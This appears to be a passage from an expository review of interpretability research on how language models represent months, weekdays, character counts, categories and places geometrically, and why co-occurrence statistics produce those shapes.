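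They first located the step at which the model combines "six" with "August". At the last token of the question, they searched for small sets of directions whose values they could copy from another question to make the model answer as if the month had changed. Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, this worked for nearly every question. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could copy the answer instead. So layer 18 combines the inputs. Yet probes found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the named month was present at the month's own token all along.

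For "six months after August", layer 18 produces an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they matched the model's normal accuracy. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, transfers from the months questions gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases.

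These transfers distinguish between the two accounts of the calculation. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months. If the model had added by moving around that circle, its activations would not have distinguished the two sums, but the copied activations produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other. The model had often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the transfer recovered the right sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases.

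Llama adds numbers using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle of period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360n/T degrees. The number 14 is at 144 degrees on the circle of period 10, 288 degrees on the circle of period 5, and, like every even number, 0 degrees on the circle of period 2. Together the circles identify the number more precisely than any one of them does.

Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained only on plain addition, then used them to steer the model's answers to the calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such edits did shift the answers as intended. But the edits had to be ten times their natural size, which suggests that these circles do not carry all the relevant information.

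Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in its feed-forward step. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the others in that step cut it only to 86 per cent. Almost all the neurons that matter for the calendar questions are among the same 28.

This result undermines the inference that a model with a circular representation also computes on the circle. The edits by Engels and colleagues remain good evidence that a model reads the starting day from a circle. But changing Monday to Thursday shifts the answer by three days whether the model then counts around the circle or converts Thursday to a number and adds, so editing the input cannot distinguish these methods. Telling them apart requires intervening on the intermediate result, where one method would give 21 and the other 9.

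The study covers a single model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not show how later layers turn 14 into February, which may involve some form of wrapping round the year. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and an earlier version of Llama, and Mistral might add differently.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues' 2024 suggestion that the circle represents time continuously has held up less well. They based it on their finding that "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday on the circle and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

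Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They also made an equally large change outside the circle's plane, along the difference between the representations of late and early times. This made the predicted time 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on which way they moved. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

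The space between days on the circle does not seem to represent uncertainty either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, rather than round the edge from one day to the other. When the researchers steered an early layer steadily round the circle, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it steered a layer close to the output, where small changes in the activations affect the output directly.

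Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states arranged in a circle. They confirmed the calendar order in three models. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although a weaker version remained when they removed those scores. Weekdays are also discrete, so the conclusion may not apply to something continuous, such as colour.

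### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. This is the best-documented case of a model computing with a curved shape. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it must work out how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits.

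The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, although a linear probe predicts the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without making the vectors much longer, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart.

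A curve also allows a comparison that a line doesn't. In a simplified version with a single circle, suppose that each character corresponds to an angle θ, so that count i lies at iθ and line width k at kθ. If an attention head rotates one of them by 5θ, the inner product of the two vectors is proportional to

cos((k − i − 5)θ),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. On a straight line, the inner product would just be proportional to i times k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

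Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the full curve. Before the head's transformation, the directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity between each count and a slightly larger width was close to 1. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17. The model then places the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

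Two interventions support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the model had to continue a text with 50-character lines. The last line already had 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations for 42 characters with its average for other counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

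The account also led to a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect. Those that disrupted line breaking most tended to be code symbols that also diverted the heads' attention.

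*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a weaker dependence on the curve. Removing a helix that represents the character count from layer 5 of a language model had little effect between 20 and 150 characters, and errors grew as lines became wider. The model may still use the helix, since other dimensions or layers may carry the same count and make up for its removal. A version of the model trained to match an ideal helix followed it more closely than one trained on line breaking itself (R² of 0.93 against 0.73), but its average error was larger (7.3 characters against 4.6). A neat shape is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does the task.

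### Categories and hierarchies

Categories such as "animal" have many members and no natural opposite, so an offset between two words does not describe them well. As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises it, Kiho Park and colleagues instead represent each member of a category by a vector, and the category by the polytope, or flat-sided solid, with those vectors as its corners. This is usually a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron. The shape alone is weak evidence, because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and larger sets of points similarly form simplices in a space with thousands of dimensions.

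More specifically, Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy predicts that the step from a category to a narrower one should be perpendicular to the vector for the broader category, so that mammal − animal is at right angles to animal. They found angles close to this and compared them with a control. Lee and colleagues object that the control is too weak. If a random vector r replaces animal, then (mammal − r)·r is close to −‖r‖², because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to everything. The contrast therefore shows little more than that r has nonzero length. The result also depends on how researchers measure angles, as does any claim about angles in representation space.

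The theory does link geometry to behaviour, but only in the last layer. There the odds between two possible next words, y and y′, depend on the inner product of the activations with the difference between the words' output vectors, γ(y) − γ(y′). Adding a vector v to the activations multiplies the odds by

exp( v·(γ(y) − γ(y′)) ).

If v points from king to queen and is perpendicular to the difference between an English word and its French translation, adding v makes the feminine word more likely without affecting the choice of language. This follows from how the model computes its output, but Lee and colleagues stress that the argument does not extend to earlier layers, where most of the computation takes place.

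Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines concepts by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so "eagle" lies within "bird". Xiong reports that the activations reproduce hierarchies from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the attribute labels, so the test partly measures agreement between two models. The test also does not check whether a model reasons with this structure.

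*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also describes a hierarchy but does not require exact right angles. It predicts that the directions of greatest variation separate broad branches of a WordNet hierarchy first and finer branches later. It derives this prediction from how often words appear near one another in text, without assuming that a model uses the hierarchy. The pattern appeared in both word embeddings and large language models.

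## Why does the geometry of representations come to mirror meaning?

Word embeddings share the circles and maps found in large language models, although they are trained only on how often pairs of words occur together. Those counts must therefore already contain whatever produces these shapes. Researchers can now derive several of the shapes from the counts, with proofs for word embeddings and less direct evidence for language models.

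### What a word embedding learns

Let P_i be the probability of picking word i at random from a text, and P_ij the probability of picking i and j as a pair of nearby words. If words were scattered independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The ratio r = P_ij/(P_i·P_j) compares the actual rate with the rate expected by chance, so r = 3 means the two words occur together three times as often as chance would predict.

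Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, adjusts word vectors so that inner products are large for pairs of words that occur together and small for random pairs. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the inner products would settle at log r, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI). But real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table of PMI values, and the 2014 result does not specify which approximation they reach. It is not a least-squares fit, which would give too much weight to pairs that almost never occur together, because log r is close to minus infinity for those pairs.

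Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the training loss instead. They replaced it with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then minimizes the squared difference between WWᵀ and a table M*, where each row of W is a word's vector and

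M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ( ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j) ) = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For ordinary word pairs, M* is close to log r. At r = 2, for example, M* is 0.67 and log r is 0.69. But M* never goes below −2, even for words that never occur together.

The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Let φ_k(i) be word i's entry in the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1. With d dimensions, the word's vector is

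w_i = ( √λ₁·φ₁(i), √λ₂·φ₂(i), …, √λ_d·φ_d(i) ),

where λ₁ to λ_d are the d largest eigenvalues. (Rotating the whole space makes no difference.) If training starts from very small vectors, it picks up these patterns one at a time, largest first. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography.

To check the approximation, the researchers computed 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies was 68.0 per cent for word2vec and 66.3 per cent for vectors calculated directly from M*. It was 8.4 per cent for a least-squares fit to PMI, or 50.6 per cent with the negative entries set to zero. We can therefore predict the shape of a word embedding by studying M*, without training anything.

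### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

*Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that vectors fitted to PMI form approximate parallelograms, and gave formulas for the errors. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues proposed a simple model of text in which the parallelograms are exact, in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, agreement between two words on attribute k multiplies their ratio r by 1 + s_k, and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − s_k, where s_k is the attribute's strength.

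Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a_k(i) is word i's value for attribute k, then

log r = constant + Σ_k γ_k·a_k(i)·a_k(j), with γ_k = ½ log( (1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k) ).

The sum is an inner product in which each attribute has its own coordinate, equal to +√γ_k or −√γ_k. Suppose royalty has strength 0.8 and gender 0.6. The coordinates are then about ±1.05 and ±0.83:

- king (1.05, 0.83)
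- queen (1.05, −0.83)
- man (−1.05, 0.83)
- woman (−1.05, −0.83)

So king − man + woman is (1.05, −0.83), exactly the vector for queen.

This would fail for a table of r itself, because that table also has eigenvectors for products of attributes. The product of royal and male is +1 for king and woman and −1 for queen and man. On that coordinate, king − man + woman is 3, while queen is −1. Korchinski and colleagues found that the logarithm also gave better analogies on Wikipedia counts.

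The model treats every combination of attributes as a word, which is false. In simulations, however, the analogies still held with only 15 per cent of the words and added noise. A harder problem is that the model cannot represent multiple meanings of a single word, such as "bank".

### Four seasons by hand

Words can differ along a continuous scale, such as time or distance, as well as by yes-or-no attributes. For words on a continuous scale, Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper on symmetry in language statistics assumes translation symmetry, meaning that the ratio r for two words depends only on how far apart they are on the scale. January and February, for example, should have about the same ratio as November and December.

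The four seasons are a small enough example to work out in full. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its neighbours and 0.2 to the opposite season.

```
          spring  summer  autumn  winter
spring     1       0.5     0.2     0.5
summer     0.5     1       0.5     0.2
autumn     0.2     0.5     1       0.5
winter     0.5     0.2     0.5     1
```

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right. A table with this property is circulant, and it has the same form as a convolution on a ring of four pixels. Its eigenvectors are therefore the same waves:

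| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect their arrangement. After scaling, the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), which are the corners of a square in calendar order. The two patterns have the same eigenvalue because moving the calendar by one season turns one into the other, apart from a change of sign. If their eigenvalues differed, the square would be stretched in one direction.

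The alternating pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the square into a saddle. The months have the same saddle shape.

The calendar order dominates only if neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones, which symmetry alone does not guarantee. If we swap the numbers, so that opposite seasons have similarity 0.5 and neighbours 0.2, the table is still circulant and has the same eigenvectors. But the alternating pattern now has an eigenvalue of 1.1, against 0.5 for the pair that places the seasons in a circle, so the strongest difference groups spring with autumn and summer with winter.

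This symmetry comes from the statistics of the text. Word2vec identifies each word by an arbitrary number, so nothing in its design relates January to February. The designer of a convolutional network puts the repeating diagonals into the weights, whereas here they are in the table of counts. If the training text had no seasonal patterns, nothing would cause the embedding to form the circle.

### Months, years and places

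For twelve months the eigenvectors are pairs of sine and cosine waves with one, two, three or more cycles per year. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. If we measure time so that a year has length 2, and σ is the distance over which the similarity falls by a factor of e, the wave with n cycles has a size proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²).

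The lowest-frequency waves have the largest amplitudes, so plotting the two leading components gives a circle, and adding the third bends the circle into a saddle shape.

Years do not wrap around, so the curve is open. Its waves have non-integer frequencies, and the faster ones add the ripples that researchers have seen in language models. The theory also predicts the curve we get by plotting any two components against each other. The real curves have kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses those years so much that the symmetry is weaker there. These kinks support the theory because they appear where the statistics depart from the assumed symmetry.

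Locations on a map have two dimensions, and the leading patterns are those that vary most slowly across the map. American states don't lie on a regular grid, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns numerically, assuming that the similarity between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. The calculated patterns resembled the leading patterns in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

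The theory also explains why a linear probe can read dates and locations from such curved shapes. The probe can approximate a straight scale, such as the year, by adding waves. With r components, the theory's bound on the squared error of the best probe falls as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

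The predictions for months and years are a fairly strict test of the theory because the researchers estimated the rate of decay from the text, not from the embeddings they wanted to explain. The predictions matched the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not the overall scale. One reason is that the simple version of the theory assumes M* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative for Wikipedia text. The researchers also adjusted some comparisons. They left out "May" when they found the main directions of the word embeddings because "may" is usually a verb, and they dropped the leading component of Gemma's states because it mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

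*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test on the names of the months, using a smaller sample of Wikipedia. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, compared with the 30 degrees predicted by the theory. After alignment, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 in the first four dimensions, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names.

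### Removing the months from one another

The circle does not seem to come directly from how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which makes all those entries of M* zero, and then calculated 1000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the deleted values.

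The information remains in the months' relations with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. To illustrate, we can add one helper word for each season to the earlier example, say "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". We give the helpers the same similarities to one another, and to the season names, as the seasons had among themselves. Then we set every similarity between season names to zero.

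For each wave, the problem reduces to a small table with two rows, (0, c) and (c, c), where c is the wave's old eigenvalue. The larger eigenvalue of this small table is 1.62c, and its eigenvector is (1, 1.62), so the wave still appears in the coordinates of the season names. If we keep only the three largest eigenvalues of the full table, the season names again lie at the corners of a square in calendar order, at a distance of 0.42 from the centre instead of 0.63. The inner product is 0.25 for spring and summer and 0.07 for spring and autumn, though the full table has zero for both pairs.

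The limited number of dimensions is essential. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the altered table would also reproduce the zeros. With fewer dimensions, it keeps only the strongest patterns, which many words contribute to.

Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability rises and falls with the season:

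P(i | t) = P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g peaks at zero. If seasonal words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives a ratio r that depends only on t_i − t_j. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the model instead of an assumption. The eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary the deletion hardly matters. Korchinski and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain an earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a pair such as king and queen.

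Two smaller tests support the explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, so these tests show that such words can restore the circle, but not how common such words are. The test on the full vocabulary didn't depend on any such choice.

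### Hierarchies, chords and stars

Karkada and colleagues list hierarchies among the structures their theory does not explain. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* has since partly explained them by replacing distance in time with distance in a family tree of concepts. In an example with the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", similarity is 0.5 within plants or within animals and 0.2 between the two groups. The pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, the largest apart from the constant pattern's. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so broad distinctions come before fine ones.

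The symmetry here is swapping the two branches below any point in the tree. Real hierarchies are lopsided, but the quantitative tests used regular trees that split in two at each step.

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetry groups. They prove that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the words' coordinates come from the basic ways that group can act by matrices. For shifts around a ring, these are the sine and cosine waves.

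Their main new example uses counts of how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near one another in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves a chord up or down, and inversion also exchanges major and minor. A table of counts that is exactly symmetric under both transformations explains 82 per cent of the variation in the actual counts. The chords' embeddings matched the theory's prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

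The major chords and the minor chords each form a circle in which neighbours are a fifth (seven semitones) apart. Transposition symmetry alone would equally allow a circle in semitone order. Bach's music determines which circle is larger, just as the similarities between neighbours determined the order of the seasons.

The theory has weaker support for stars and other celestial objects, which some language models arrange according to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues recovered part of this arrangement from the word counts of four astronomy books, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. They chose books that were guides to the stars, so the result shows that such text is sufficient to recover part of the arrangement, but it doesn't show that language models learned the arrangement from such text.

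### From word embeddings to language models

All these proofs concern word embeddings, but a language model, unlike an embedding, can change a word's representation to suit the context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, its representation lay off the circle of months in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. A theory based on one table of word pairs can't explain this change.

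Language models may share the shapes because of the order in which they learn. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which transformers learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns, so later learning may build on the geometry those correlations produced. Attention may provide another link. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies how attention, averaged over a large body of text, transforms representations from one layer to the next, and reports that this average correlates strongly with word co-occurrence.

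The causal evidence is still weaker for language models than for word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues edited the table an embedding is built from but did not train a language model on altered text. For Gemma, they show that the predicted and observed shapes agree. Deleting sentences that mention two months would probably be a poor test, because other seasonal words would preserve the circle.

The theory also predicts positions only for words. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates filled in the loop between the months as predicted. But no similar set of words lies between Monday and Tuesday, so we can't tell from the counts for the weekday names what the points between them mean. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the model has seven separate weekday states.

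### Other accounts

Language models train by predicting the next token, so a theory based on that task would apply to them more directly. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) study a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average from its entries. They argue that, with long training, the word and context vectors come to approximately factorise this table, and that larger patterns form earlier. On a small set of sentences about organisms, the largest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

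This account also traces meaning to the leading patterns in a table of text statistics, but it idealises the network by letting each context have any vector. Its main result also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2 2B has 2304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) adds symmetry to this approach. In its example, a project that starts on Monday finishes on Tuesday in half the cases, on Wednesday in 30 per cent and on Thursday in 20 per cent. If the same percentages hold for every starting day, shifting every day forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged. The analysis covers small sets of tokens and contexts like these, not a whole language model.

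Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the concept instead of the text, treating a feature such as colour or date as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that values correspond continuously to directions in representation space, and that for nearby values cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of squared distance. Lengths along the resulting curve are then proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the order along the curve had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because it lets the next layer compute more functions of the date in a single linear step.

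Modell and colleagues' theory assumes the connection between similarity and distance that the co-occurrence theory tries to derive, but the two theories don't fit together perfectly. If similarity decays exponentially, the squared distance between the vectors of two nearby dates is proportional to the interval between them, not to its square. Halving the interval between measured points then makes the measured length of the curve about 1.4 times greater, and repeated halving makes it grow without limit. Modell and colleagues' assumption can still hold if the embedding drops the fastest waves, as it does when it has few dimensions.

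*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share directions and interfere with each other. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on lists of the words present in passages of Wikipedia. They found that this interference, which earlier work treated as noise, can help when features are correlated. If a passage contains "December", the shared directions help the network reconstruct "Christmas". The months again form a circle, with seasonal words near the matching months.

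This agrees with the co-occurrence theory about the source of the circle, but the same statistics can produce different shapes depending on the network's size and how it trains. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a ring, a network with a ReLU formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. On real text, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another as the number of dimensions grew.

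Prieto and colleagues also show that a map can form without correlations in the input. They trained a small network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, using the 1000 largest American cities and showing each pair only once. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98. When they kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, the network was still 93 per cent accurate. When they removed those directions, its accuracy fell from 98 to 22 per cent. No city appeared with its neighbours more often than with distant cities, so the map came from the task, which is easy to solve by subtracting coordinates. A language model has to answer questions about places and is also trained on text in which nearby places occur together, so its map could come from either source or both. Prieto and colleagues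 leave open how to separate the two in a real language model.

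## When is a geometric pattern a fact about the network and its subject matter?

The circles and maps found in language models depend on how we measure distances and angles between activations. Researchers usually use Euclidean measurements, but the network may not depend on them. We can often rewrite the network's weights so that the distances and angles change while every output stays the same.

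### Same outputs, different angles

For example, suppose one token in an attention layer has the query q = (3, 2), and two others have the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1). The attention weights depend on the keys only through the scores, which are q·k₁ = 3 and q·k₂ = 2. If we double the matrix that produces the queries and halve the one that produces the keys, the query becomes (6, 4) and the keys become (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The keys are half as long, but the scores are still 3 and 2, so the attention weights don't change.

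Another rewriting, which changes the angles too, replaces every key (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every query (c, d) with (c, d − c). The keys are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. The query is (3, −1), and the scores are again 3 and 2. In general, we can multiply the keys by any invertible matrix M if we multiply the queries by the transpose of M⁻¹.

Rotary position encodings allow less freedom, because they rotate pairs of coordinates and the rewriting has to commute with those rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that we can still rotate and rescale each pair separately, which is enough to change lengths and angles.

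This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a network that have identical outputs. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries that actually occur, which measures how much the scores would change if one key replaced the other. For the query above, this value is 1 in all three versions.

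The output layer has the same freedom because it too uses only inner products, between the last layer's activations λ and each word's output vector γ(y). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of A.

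Training, however, can give Euclidean geometry a special status. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can do this, with independent concepts nearly perpendicular. A penalty on squared weights also favors some weights over others that compute the same function. For example, if the query and key matrices each have a sum of squares of 1, doubling one and halving the other leaves the attention scores unchanged but raises the total from 2 to 4.25. Euclidean angles in a trained network may therefore be informative, but they reflect the training as well as the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they ask anyone who claims more to show that it recurs across training runs.

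### Which changes only redescribe a representation?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text, as directions in representation space. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis covers several related claims, and that we cannot tell which one a researcher is making until we know which representations count as equivalent.

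Their proposal applies invariance and equivariance to research methods. We first choose a group of transformations that only redescribe the activations. This group must include every rewriting that the architecture allows without changing the outputs. If we transform the activations, the method for finding a direction or subspace must give a correspondingly transformed result, and any claim about that result must stay true. A claim is stronger if it holds under a larger group of transformations.

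| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Affine maps (any invertible matrix, then a shift) | Parallelograms; points on a straight line; the dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections; whether a linear probe with a constant term can read a property |
| Similarities (rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shifts) | All of the above, plus angles between offsets, ratios of distances and nearest neighbours |
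| Isometries (rotation, reflection and shifts) | All of the above, plus distances and the size of an edit to the activations |

If king, man, woman and queen form a parallelogram, they still form one after any affine map, but the offset method picks its answer by angle, so it might choose a different word. An affine map can also squash the circle of months into a thin ellipse. The months keep their order around it, but neighbouring months are no longer all about 30 degrees apart.

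An offset and a probe's weights are also different kinds of object, even though they are lists of the same length. If the activations h become Ah, an offset v such as queen − king becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must be multiplied by the transpose of A⁻¹ to keep the reading w·h the same. For example, if an offset and a probe are both (0, 1) and the activations change as the keys did in the second rewriting above, the offset becomes (1, 1) and the probe stays (0, 1). Researchers often compare probes with offsets by angle or add a probe's weights to the activations, and both practices assume a particular geometry.

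Yao and colleagues find a similar shift in Arditi and colleagues' study of how models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the activations and, separately, removed the activations' component along its direction. The vector's length affects only the first edit. Both edits worked, but they support different claims about a "refusal direction".

Rewriting the queries and keys does not change the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. Most of the probes behind the earlier findings about circles and maps read from this stream, so the rewriting does not refute those findings. Angles in the stream may still depend on the training run.

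### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues try to use meaning to choose the right geometry. They call two concepts causally separable if we can vary each freely without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because a word cannot switch to both French and Russian at once. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

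To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to use

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction.

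This choice has two advantages. It gives the same answer in all equivalent versions of the output layer, because multiplying the output vectors by A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ and the A's cancel. Park and colleagues also prove that a causal inner product converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction to add to the activations to change it. This connects probes to offsets, at least in the last layer.

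But right angles under this inner product are poor evidence about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the later tests by Park's group on categories and hierarchies, using material that should have failed them. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. A nonsense category containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" gave the same pattern as real categories, and so did random output vectors that came from no trained model.

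Whitening explains most of this, because it can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words. Any invented hierarchy then passes the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but random directions in them are still nearly perpendicular. A useful test would have to show that related concepts are not perpendicular.

The definition also covers only concepts that distinguish pairs of single words. It is unclear what pair would isolate truthfulness. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they also name different playing cards.

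### Close in use or close in meaning?

Even with the right way to measure distance, two words can be close for reasons other than similar meaning. Word vectors rely on the distributional hypothesis, that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives the example that words often found with "drive" probably refer to things people can drive. But opposites like "hot" and "cold" also share many contexts, since both appear with "water", "weather" and "tap".

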